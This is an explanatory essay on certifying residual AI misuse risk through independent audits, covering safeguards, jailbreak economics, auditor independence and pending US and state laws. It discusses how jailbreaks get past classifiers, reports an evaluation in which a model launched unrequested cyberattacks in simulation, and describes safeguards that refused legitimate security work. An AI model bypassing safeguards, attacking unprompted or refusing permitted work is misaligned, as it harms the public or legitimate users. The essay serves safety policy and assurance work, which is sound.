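# How third-party auditors should certify that the remaining risk of AI misuse is acceptable

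## What is certified, and why zero risk cannot be

Misuse is a person's deliberate use of an AI model to cause serious harm, such as a cyberattack or a biological attack. Developers try to prevent it with safeguards such as refusal training, automatic screening of requests and answers, identity checks, account bans and monitoring. Skilled people keep finding ways past these safeguards, so a third-party auditor, meaning an organisation independent of the developer, cannot honestly certify that misuse of a model is impossible. The auditor can instead certify that, for specified attackers, harms and a specified period, the risk that remains with the safeguards in place is below a level fixed in advance.

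Withholding every capable model would avoid the problem, but it would also forgo major benefits. When Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it warned that without safeguards people could use the model's cybersecurity skills to do serious damage. Defenders want the same skills to find the flaws in their own software before an intruder does.

### Safeguards and jailbreaks

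In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, sorted safeguards into three groups in its *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. System safeguards stop people with access from getting harmful behaviour from the model. Access safeguards keep attackers from reaching the system, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two effective as attack techniques change.

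Fable 5 has safeguards of each kind. Anthropic trained the model to decline dangerous requests and added classifiers, separate AI systems that check each exchange for signs of a harmful task. When a classifier flags an exchange, a less capable model answers instead. Anthropic also keeps all traffic for 30 days, partly so that its staff can find attacks spread over many requests. Identity determines access to a second product, Mythos, which is the same underlying model with some safeguards removed. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research must apply to use Mythos.

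Engineers call such layering defence in depth. The International AI Safety Report (2025) describes it as a way to limit the damage when one safeguard fails. How much it helps depends on whether the layers fail together. If two filters each miss one harmful request in a hundred and their errors are independent, both will miss only one in ten thousand. But an auditor has no reason to assume independence when both filters are AI systems trained on similar examples.

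A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A narrow jailbreak works on few harmful requests, and a universal jailbreak works on many. The difference matters because a serious attack takes many steps, and someone with a narrow jailbreak gets an answer at one step and is then stuck at the next. Davies's *State of Jailbreaks* describes universal jailbreaks as letting a user carry out harmful processes that require many exchanges with the model.

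AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. Some newer systems have gone longer without a known universal jailbreak. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic knew of none for Fable 5, although AISI had made progress towards one in a brief test before the launch. Anthropic still expected someone to find one eventually, as it wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*.

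A buyer or regulator therefore learns very little from the existence of a jailbreak, since nearly every product has one. Products differ in how much work a jailbreak takes. The research organisation FAR.AI compared four leading models under identical conditions for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) and found that the cost of reliably jailbreaking them differed more than a hundredfold. AISI also found large differences between developers, and between subjects within one model, with defences against biological misuse usually the strongest. It attributed most of the variation to the effort developers had put into their defences, and very little to the model's capability.

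### Why bypasses persist

No developer can list every harmful request in advance, so developers train the system on examples of what to answer and what to refuse, and it extrapolates a boundary from them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a typical method, in which developers write rules that define permitted and harmful content, generate many examples from those rules, and train one classifier to screen requests and another to screen answers.

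These examples cover a tiny part of what people can type. Everywhere else the boundary is an approximation, so the classifier lets some harmful requests through and stops some harmless ones. More and better data improve the approximation, but no model generalises perfectly, as the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security points out in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026). Ordinary users seldom come across the errors that would help an attacker, but attackers search for them and can keep trying until somebody closes their account. If each attempt had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of working, a person who made a thousand attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

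Repairs help only with errors that someone has reported. According to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026), companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know of it, but researchers consistently find more.

There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that a perfect filter can be built. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves, under cryptographic assumptions, that for some language models, no prompt filter that runs significantly faster than the model itself can tell certain harmful prompts from innocent ones. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model they construct may behave in a contrived way. The theorem gives no failure rate for any commercial product, and a particular model might still be easy to filter. But it does rule out a general guarantee that an efficient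 outside filter will work for whatever model a developer builds.

Measurements support this. In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt (2026) gave filters increasing computing power and estimated how often harmful outputs still got through. The rate fell at first, then levelled off above zero for every model and filter type in the study. An auditor can conclude that more filtering reduces risk up to a point but will not eliminate it.

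### The price of a stricter boundary

A developer can always catch more attackers by blocking more requests, but this also blocks more legitimate users. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four classes. "Prohibited use" includes building ransomware, and "high-risk dual use" includes penetration testing, in which a specialist attacks a system with its owner's permission. "Low-risk dual use" includes finding flaws that other tools can already find, and "benign use" includes ordinary debugging. On Fable 5, Anthropic aims to block everything in the first two classes. It also blocks a large share of the low-risk class as a safety margin, so that a request that narrowly gets past the block is probably still harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) therefore treats a jailbreak as minor if it unlocks only requests within this margin.

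An authorised penetration tester and a criminal can send exactly the same request. They differ in who they are and whose permission they have, but the text may not show either. No amount of training data would solve this, because even a classifier that interpreted every request correctly would have to block the tester or allow the criminal. This is why developers combine classifiers with identity checks.

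Safeguards can get in the way of legitimate users. At launch, Fable 5's safeguards intervened in less than 5% of sessions on average, and they diverted most questions about biology and chemistry to the weaker model. SC Media quoted Valentina Palmiotti, a security researcher at IBM, complaining that Fable refused even to read a blog post if it touched on security. Later that month, after Amazon researchers reported a jailbreak that led to the model's temporary suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier that stopped the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before.

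Better engineering can improve this trade-off. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Perez and Sharma, 2026) describes a system in which a classifier that takes little compute screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to one that takes more. The system refused 0.05% of production traffic while resisting universal jailbreaks well. That figure is not comparable with the one for Fable 5, which counts whole sessions, but it shows that strong protection need not mean constant refusals. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that the safeguards on Fable 5.1 produced fewer false alarms than those on Fable 5 at launch, though they still triggered more readily than those on another of its models, Opus 5.

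A developer could tighten its classifiers for the audit and loosen them once customers complained about blocked harmless prompts, so the results hold only for the settings tested. In *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, asks developers to publish false-positive rates on harmless prompts next to their robustness results. With both numbers, an auditor can judge how likely the developer is to keep the tested settings.

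### Residual risk as expected harm

Residual risk is the expected harm from misuse that remains once the safeguards are in place. In its simplest form it is a product of four quantities:

expected harm per year = serious attempts per year × share that get past the safeguards × added chance that the attack succeeds × harm per successful attack

The third quantity reflects uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than with the other tools available. The baseline is those other tools and the level of risk with them. The invented numbers below show how the sum works out for a small service and a mass-market one.

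| | Small service | Mass-market service |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts per year | 20 | 2,000 |
| Share that get past the safeguards | 10% | 1% |
| Added chance that the attack succeeds | 1% | 1% |
| Harm per successful attack | $50 million | $50 million |
| Expected harm per year | $1 million | $10 million |

A bypass exists on the small service, and about two attackers a year use it, causing one additional successful attack every fifty years on average. The mass-market service has safeguards ten times as good, but its expected harm is ten times as high because a hundred times as many people try. Two thousand serious attempts is a plausible figure. A service with 200 million users would reach it if one user in a hundred thousand tried, and Anthropic has described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

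The sum can also change while the model stays the same. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, when, Anthropic assumes, no other tool could find the flaw. Today every security scanner detects Log4Shell, so Anthropic would score the same jailbreak at zero. The sum rises when a developer makes a model more capable without changing its safeguards, because each bypass is then more useful to the person who has it.

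Real cases are harder than those in the table because nobody knows precisely how many serious attempts there are, and an average treats a frequent small loss and a very rare catastrophe as equal whenever frequency times size of loss is the same. The formula is still useful to an auditor because it separates the quantities that need evidence. A jailbreak mainly affects the second quantity.

### Four kinds of outside scrutiny

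Outsiders already examine AI developers in several ways, and press reports and company statements often run them together.

Testing a model produces a measurement that applies to the configuration tested. Government bodies run these tests, chiefly AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as do private organisations such as FAR.AI and the red teams that developers hire to try to defeat their safeguards. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, for instance, AISI tested whether the model would launch cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, with its cyber classifiers switched off to see what it would attempt without them (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). That design suited the question, but the result doesn't estimate what a criminal could achieve with the classifiers on.

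Auditing a company means checking its conduct against rules, often its own. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies in 2025 that had published policies for handling severe risks (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*). In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors to verify such commitments with deep access to confidential information, and to examine the whole organisation, including its security and decision-making. A small number of private and non-profit assessors do some of this under individually negotiated contracts. Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice at the lowest of their four assurance levels. An Illinois law will require large developers to have yearly independent audits from 2028. A company can pass this kind of audit and still pose a high risk, because the rules it follows may be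 weak.

Reviewing a risk report means criticising the developer's own account of the dangers its models pose. In October 2026, METR published a review of part of a risk report by Anthropic. That part covered misalignment, in which a model itself acts against its developer's intentions, not misuse. A reviewer can expose a bad argument without deciding whether the risk is tolerable.

An auditor who certifies that a risk is acceptable signs a conclusion that the residual risk is below a stated level, and invites others to rely on it. Hardly anyone does this for AI misuse today. GovAI observes that there is no agreed way even to judge whether safeguards are effective. The nearest thing to an official verdict on Fable 5 was CAISI's view, as Anthropic reported it, that the model's safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". That view came from a competent tester, but it didn't specify an attacker,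 a harm, a period or a level of risk, so nobody could later show that it was wrong.

To begin certification, a developer or regulator appoints an independent auditor and secures the access that the auditor needs. Before anyone sees the evidence, the parties write down the exact claim to be certified and set the acceptance criterion, which is the level below which they will tolerate the remaining risk. They do this first so that no one is tempted to fit the criterion to the evidence. The auditor then assesses the uplift studies and the red team's results, and tests whether together they support the developer's safety case, a structured argument that the risk is below that level. The auditor signs an opinion only after this review, and the opinion states its limits and expiry date. The auditor withdraws the opinion if circumstances change and is legally liable for careless work.

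## Appointing an independent auditor and securing access

In most industries that rely on outside auditors, the company under audit chooses the auditor, pays the fee and receives the report. This gives an auditor who wants repeat business a reason to be lenient. Misuse certification would start with the same conflict, because a developer would be hiring the firm whose favourable opinion it needs to launch a product. Before any testing starts, the parties therefore have to settle who selects the auditor, who pays, what else the auditor may sell to the developer, how long it may serve, what it may see, and who checks its work.

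### Who selects and who pays

The best evidence on how to select and pay auditors comes from factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to have a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its auditor, who visited in three seasons, measured pollutants and reported to the regulator.

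The rules were strict on paper. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. A plant could buy an audit for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, then about $200 to $300, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors cannot have been taking all the readings.

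The experiment covered 473 plants, 240 of which stayed under the old system. At the other 233, the researchers chose the auditor at random and paid a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000. Towards the end, the colleges did the same back-checks at some of the plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare reported with actual pollution in both groups.

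Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for suspended particles, a common air pollutant, but back-checks found that 59% exceeded it. In a narrow band just below the limit were 73% of the auditors' readings, compared with 19% of the back-check readings. Across all pollutants, 29% of auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. The reforms cut such false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from picking more honest firms.

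Pollution fell too, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the regulator's harshest penalties. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed. Accurate reports seem to have reduced pollution because the regulator was prepared to act on them.

Duflo and colleagues tested the reforms as a package, so their separate effects are unknown. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay had an effect of its own. They also argue that the reforms depend on each other. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would still win clients, and without back-checks a plant could secretly pay its assigned auditor to be lenient. Some misreporting continued even under the full package. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that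 the regulator nevertheless adopted random assignment in 2015, and that its new guidelines also require someone to double-check the auditors' work.

Not all of this transfers to AI. A second inspector can measure the particle concentration in a chimney, but two honest red teams may reach different results because one is more skilled. Paying auditors for agreement with a back-check could discourage the better team from reporting what only it had found. Accuracy pay could instead be limited to the parts of a misuse audit that have checkable answers, such as whether a known jailbreak still works, whether the classifiers ran on all traffic, and whether the developer closed the accounts it says it closed.

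A client that chooses its own auditor can also pressure it. On 25 January 2019 a dam holding mining waste collapsed near Brumadinho in Brazil and killed 270 people. The Brazilian arm of TÜV SÜD, a German certification company, had declared the dam stable in 2018. A dam's safety factor is its strength divided by the load on it, so a dam with a factor below 1 should fail. TÜV SÜD's engineers calculated 1.09 for the case in which waterlogged waste suddenly loses its strength. They signed the declaration even though the usual minimum was 1.3. In May 2018 one of them had warned colleagues that the dam might not pass, and that Vale, the mine's owner, would pressure them and ask whether they would sign anyway. Prosecutors later alleged that the prospect of more work from Vale had swayed the firm.

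Brazil's mining regulator afterwards wrote the 1.3 minimum into its rules, and the legislature banned dams of that design. In 2021 Vale agreed to a settlement of 37.7 billion reais, about $7 billion, with the state of Minas Gerais. Prosecutors charged sixteen people from the two companies with homicide in January 2020, but the case moved from state to federal court and had not produced a verdict by the end of 2025. TÜV SÜD denies liability, and victims are suing it in Munich. An AI auditor could expect similar pressure in the week before a major launch, and would find it easier to resist if someone else had set the minimum and the client could not choose the next auditor.

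For AI, Brundage and colleagues want a rule that payment never depends on the findings. They consider this rule insufficient because an auditor may still expect a favourable report to bring further work or continued access. In January 2026 they called for progress on other payment models by the end of the year. One option, modelled on Gujarat, is for developers to pay a levy into a common fund and for a regulator or independent board to draw the auditor from a list of qualified firms without conflicts.

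The small number of clients strengthens the case for a levy. Professional codes in other fields often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. A firm whose clients all pay the same needs at least seven of them to keep each below 15%, and eleven to keep each below 10%. METR found twelve companies with published risk policies. If each used one auditor, only one specialist firm could meet either benchmark. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher threshold, or that auditors could take on other kinds of client. Even with few clients, central payment would make an auditor's income depend less on any one client's goodwill.

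If the developer continues to choose and pay the auditor, it should at least publish the fee. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderately thorough audit lasting several months costs $1 million or more, though they call their estimates very uncertain. If a developer had paid a tenth of that, readers would have reason to suspect, as the researchers in Gujarat did, that the fee was too low to pay for a proper audit.

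### Other work and length of service

Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron, which collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts from investors. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services, so a partner who challenged the accounts risked losing the other work as well as the audit. Andersen's staff destroyed Enron documents as investigators closed in, and a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had lost its clients.

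Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which barred auditors of listed companies from selling those clients bookkeeping, financial system design and several other services. A committee of independent directors, rather than management, had to hire the auditor, and the partner in charge had to hand over to another partner after five years. The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit body that decides who may perform these audits and can investigate and fine firms. Companies continued to pay their auditors. Congress also did not require companies to change audit firms periodically, although Duflo and colleagues note that three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, had testified in favour of this.

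Security advice is the side business that would tempt an AI auditor. A red team that finds a jailbreak can offer to help fix it, and a firm that helped design a classifier would be judging its own work if it later certified the model. A strict rule would bar the auditor and its affiliates from advising the developer on safeguards during the audit and for a period before it. The auditor could still report every weakness it found, but any paid help with fixing them would have to come from someone else.

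An auditor's staff can also have conflicts of interest. Many people with the right skills own shares in the companies the auditor would examine, often because they used to work there, and shares in a private company are hard to sell quickly. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding direct equity in the client and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. If a long waiting period before former employees can join an audit would exclude too many of them, recent employees could work as subcontractors on a narrow technical task, but not lead the audit.

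Limits on how long an auditor can serve have a mixed record. Gujarat's three-year limit did not stop false reporting, since a plant could replace one lenient auditor with another. Frequent changes also lose what auditors have learned, which matters with systems as complicated as these. A fixed term of perhaps three years, which the developer could neither renew nor cut short, would give the auditor time to learn the system and no reason to be lenient in the hope of renewal.

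### What the auditor may see

An honest certifier can still miss a danger that the company has not disclosed. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises employees of aircraft makers to do much of its certification work on its behalf. Boeing's employees did this work on the 737 MAX. The aircraft had new flight-control software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down based on readings from a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and 346 people died.

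In 2020, a US House committee investigating the crashes reported that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to the software in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA, although some employees authorised to act for the agency knew. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the authorised employees who answered said they had experienced undue pressure. In December 2020, Congress required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about such systems, required the FAA to approve the individual employees who act for it, and introduced penalties for managers who interfere with them.

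Developers run most of the tests on their own safeguards, so an AI auditor who accepts their summaries is in much the same position as the FAA. The auditor needs the raw results, including those from tests the developer abandoned, and should repeat a sample of the tests. The auditor also needs access to the system with its safeguards off, to measure what an attacker would gain from the model, and with the safeguards set exactly as they are for customers, to measure how hard that gain is to obtain. Finally, the auditor needs records of flagged traffic, account bans, reported jailbreaks and how long each fix took.

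Brundage and colleagues sort auditors' access into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Each level includes the access of the one below it, and auditors have to take less on trust at higher levels.

| Level | Length and rough cost | Access to systems | Access to the company | What auditors can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Queries to several versions of the model, with classifiers on or off | Written statements, organisation chart, interviews with key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
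| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Partial access to internals; samples of training and testing logs; power to remove and examine every safeguard | Safety cases, decision records, past incidents, interviews across departments | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models and training data; continuous monitoring | Any system, process or decision; internal messages about safety | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties |
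| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs and checks on the hardware | Several independently chosen teams; inspections at short notice | Entirely new methods of evasion |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought only AAL-1 was achievable immediately. They expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026 if companies invested in it, and thought the two highest levels might be possible during 2027. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

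AAL-1 is too weak for a certificate of acceptable misuse risk. Auditors at that level rely heavily on the developer's own statements, and they typically conclude that a few weeks of testing found no evidence of a dangerous ability, which does not show that expected harm is below a stated figure. At AAL-2, auditors reproduce some of the developer's internal tests, examine its safety case and verify that the system they tested is the one the public uses. The last check is essential because test results hold only for the settings tested. Auditors at AAL-2 still assume that nobody is actively deceiving them, and they should state that assumption in their opinion.

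Developers have good reason to worry about this access, because someone who stole the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, could run it without any of the outer safeguards. To reduce this risk, auditors can work on the developer's premises or on monitored laptops, and different auditors can examine different parts of the system. Anthropic and AISI have also tried software that lets the evaluator and developer run a test without revealing their secrets to each other, but so far only with small models that are not in commercial use.

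The auditor's prompts must also be kept secret from the developer, which could otherwise block those particular prompts without fixing the underlying weakness. The contract should guarantee a test environment that the developer cannot observe, enough computing power and time, and a quick way to settle disputes over access. If a developer refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. For a misuse certificate, that would mean assuming that an unexamined safeguard does not work.

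### Who checks the auditor

Financial auditing has licences, detailed standards and an inspectorate, and its failure rate is still high. In 2024 the PCAOB's inspectors found that auditors had gathered too little evidence to support their opinion in 39% of the audits they reviewed, down from 46% in 2023. At the four largest firms the figure was 20%, down from 26%. Inspectors deliberately pick many audits that look risky, so these figures probably overstate the average failure rate, and a poor audit does not mean the accounts were wrong. AI auditors, who have no settled standards and far less practice, should not expect to do better.

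Brundage and colleagues propose a similar body for AI, with the power to inspect audits and revoke an auditor's accreditation. As in Gujarat, this body could have a second team repeat a random share of each auditor's tests. The team could use a frozen copy of the system, so that an update between the two rounds of testing could not cause different results.

The inspectorate could also test auditors directly. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal in which the person commissioning the work secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. They thought back-checks were a good substitute in their setting. Secret changes are more practical in AI, because a developer can weaken one classifier in a test copy without endangering anybody. If an inspectorate arranged ten such weaknesses across several audits and the auditor found six, readers would learn something about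 the auditor's miss rate, which they couldn't learn from its qualifications. The planted weaknesses would have to resemble real ones, or auditors would learn to look for the planted ones.

### What Illinois requires

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers. California and New York also impose safety and reporting duties on large developers, but not an annual audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires the audits from 1 January 2028. The requirement applies to companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

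The developer selects and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The Act does not define "financial interest". The term presumably does not cover fees as such, since the developer pays for the audit, so it probably would not exclude a firm that also earns large consulting fees from the same developer. The audit provisions do not ban auditors from selling other services to the developer, limit how long they can serve, or set up a system for accrediting them. An Illinois developer could therefore keep the same auditor for ten years and buy security advice from it throughout.

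The auditor must have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. It must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which hardly exist yet for frontier AI.

Auditors may see all materials reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. The developer may require auditors to read these on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These limits protect secrets but could leave the auditor without the working papers that a later inspector would need.

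Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The report must describe the methods used, the people involved, their conflicts of interest and any material departure from the rules, and the lead auditor must sign it. Developers may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but must explain the redactions where they can. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive a redacted copy. The Illinois General Assembly evidently expected these two offices to obtain some unredacted reports, because another clause exempts any they hold from public-records requests. However, the audit provisions do not guarantee that they will receive them.

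The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with one section of the Act, which is a narrower task than certification. That section requires the developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer sets its risk thresholds and chooses its safeguards, but the developer decides what those thresholds and safeguards are, and they may be lax.

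The Act's definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out much of what such a certificate would have to cover. It requires a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. Expert-level help with a biological or chemical weapon counts. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts with no meaningful human oversight. A criminal who directs the model through each stage of an attack on a hospital would therefore apparently fall outside the definition, however many people died. The Act also excludes information available in similar form from sources other than AI models, which roughly amounts to measuring uplift against a baseline.

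A developer that fails to have the audit done, or breaks its own framework, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only the attorney general can bring a case. The Act sets no penalty for a careless auditor.

### European rules and federal proposals

The European Union asks for outside evaluation of models but lets the developer decide whether the risk is acceptable. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to have independent external evaluators test models that may pose systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests. They may skip the external evaluation if the model is similarly safe to one already assessed, or if they searched early and found no qualified evaluator. In the second case, they must account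 for the added uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable.

That exception is realistic given the shortage of evaluators, but it also gives a developer a reason to offer unattractive terms, since a failed search releases the developer from the duty. The AI Act itself gives the European Commission the stronger power to evaluate a model on its own authority and appoint independent experts to do so, which takes the choice of evaluator away from the developer.

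In the United States, some federal proposals would ask auditors for a judgement much closer to certification. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft published by Representative Jay Obernolte, would have CAISI license private auditors, called independent verification organizations, and require large developers to retain one. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), these auditors would report twice a year on whether a developer's framework, governance and monitoring were adequate for "achieving acceptable levels of mitigation of catastrophic risks", though someone would still have to decide what "acceptable" means. CAISI could revoke a licence for serious failures of independence, according to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Obernolte's office. The draft would also make auditors immune from claims for losses caused by a model they had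 audited.

Obernolte, Representative Lori Trahan and four other members introduced a related bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral to two House committees. The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), would also have licensed auditors assess whether the frameworks of "very large" developers are adequate. It sorts developers by their spending on AI development over three years, whereas Illinois uses revenue. OpenAI has endorsed the bill, as CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported in September.

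Trahan has since revised it, and two rivals have appeared: the SAFE AI Act (a bipartisan discussion draft) and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced AI, and each would let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would go furthest by requiring approval before every release. None of the three would override stronger state laws. Even so, Illinois lets a developer meet its duties under the state Act by following a federal law that the state has designated as equivalent, provided that the federal law also requires independent audits.

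These bills may take a long time to pass, but developers face an earlier deadline. Hashim and colleagues reported on 4 December 2026 that a White House body called the SI Force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. With so little time, developers will probably hire evaluators they already know, under contracts they draft themselves. If so, the contracts could at least bar the auditor from selling the developer other services, set a fixed term, require the fee to be published and guarantee access at AAL-2.

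### Government evaluators or private firms

Government evaluators such as AISI and CAISI avoid part of the conflict of interest because they do not depend on fees from developers. They can also use classified information about what attackers want and can do, which private firms seldom see. Brundage and colleagues expect AAL-4 audits to need government involvement for access to this information, as well as for legitimacy and enforcement.

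But a government can have its own reasons to be lenient, for example if it wants its companies to stay ahead of foreign rivals. It may also struggle to hire people whom the developers can pay far more. The FAA was a public certifier with legal powers, and it still handed much of its work to Boeing's staff. Brundage and colleagues favour a market of private and non-profit auditors partly because they doubt governments alone will have enough expertise, capacity and speed.

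Both would recruit from the same small group of specialists and have to work with immature methods. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes it as "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know, and finds little agreement on the key risks. Requiring audits before there are enough qualified auditors is likely to produce superficial audits, whoever performs them. Random assignment would suffer too, because if there were only three firms and two had conflicts, the third would always be chosen.

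Critics of mandatory audits also allege regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. They suspect that established companies can afford audits and their smaller competitors cannot. Large developers have been prominent supporters of regulation. OpenAI endorsed the FRONTIER Act, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has repeatedly asked Congress to regulate frontier companies. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals have been received coolly outside Anthropic.

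A $1 million audit would cost a company at the Illinois revenue threshold 0.2% of its annual revenue, and smaller companies are exempt, so the fees alone do not support this claim. The content of the standards is a more serious concern. If the largest developers write the audit criteria, the criteria may describe whatever those developers already do. This would burden a competitor with a different but equally safe design while requiring nothing new of the largest developers. Capture can also happen through the auditors, when a few firms depend on a few clients and exchange staff with them.

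Dividing the work would reduce both dangers. A public body would set the criteria, collect the levy, assign the auditors and recheck a sample of their work. Accredited private teams would do most of the testing, and government evaluators would run the tests that need classified information. The lead auditor would need enough access to the government evaluators' findings to take responsibility for the whole opinion.

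## Writing the claim to be certified

Before testing starts, the auditor and the developer have to agree on a claim that the evidence could refute. "The model is safe from misuse" is not such a claim, because after a successful attack the developer could still reply that the attacker was unusually skilled, that the damage was not serious, or that the model had changed since the audit. A testable claim rules out these replies in advance. AISI treats stating the requirement as the first step in evaluating safeguards, and advises developers to include the attackers they are considering and any assumptions they make.

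*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer who claims that its AI assistant, with safeguards in place, does not cause expected large-scale harm above a threshold T. To test this claim, an auditor would need to know which version of the model it covers, how people access the model, who the attackers are, what they are trying to do, how to count the harm, what to compare it with, and how long the claim holds.

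### The parts of a claim

The claim should identify the model, its safeguards and their settings. It should also list the tools the model can use, such as a web browser. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model's abilities depend partly on its tools and on how people prompt it. But an exact list of safeguards would soon be out of date. The developer in Clymer and colleagues' example retrains its classifiers every 24 hours to block newly found jailbreaks, so a certificate for one version would lapse within a day. The claim can instead say which changes the developer may make freely, such as adding new jailbreaks to the training data, and which need the auditor's agreement, such as making a classifier more lenient.

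The route of access matters because the safeguards around a public app do nothing to stop a person who has stolen the model's weights. Clymer and colleagues consider only an assistant that people use through the developer's programming interface (API). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers both the use of products and the theft of weights. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) multiply expected harm by a factor that depends on the route. The factor is 1 for a public API and lower for restricted access. It can exceed 1 for open-weight models because anyone can copy the published weights, retrain the model and remove its safeguards. Anterola and colleagues chose these factors by judgement, so an auditor would need better evidence for the numbers.

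"Cyberattack" is too broad a description of the pathway to harm. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) breaks it into scenarios that each specify an attacker, a target and a method. In one, criminals enter a small company's network through a flaw in an internet-facing application, then hold its data to ransom. A narrow pathway is easier to test, but the developer must then justify leaving out the others. The developer described by Clymer and colleagues has to show separately that its assistant cannot raise risk above the threshold by any pathway except the one tested. Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems, so auditors should expect to list many of these misuses themselves.

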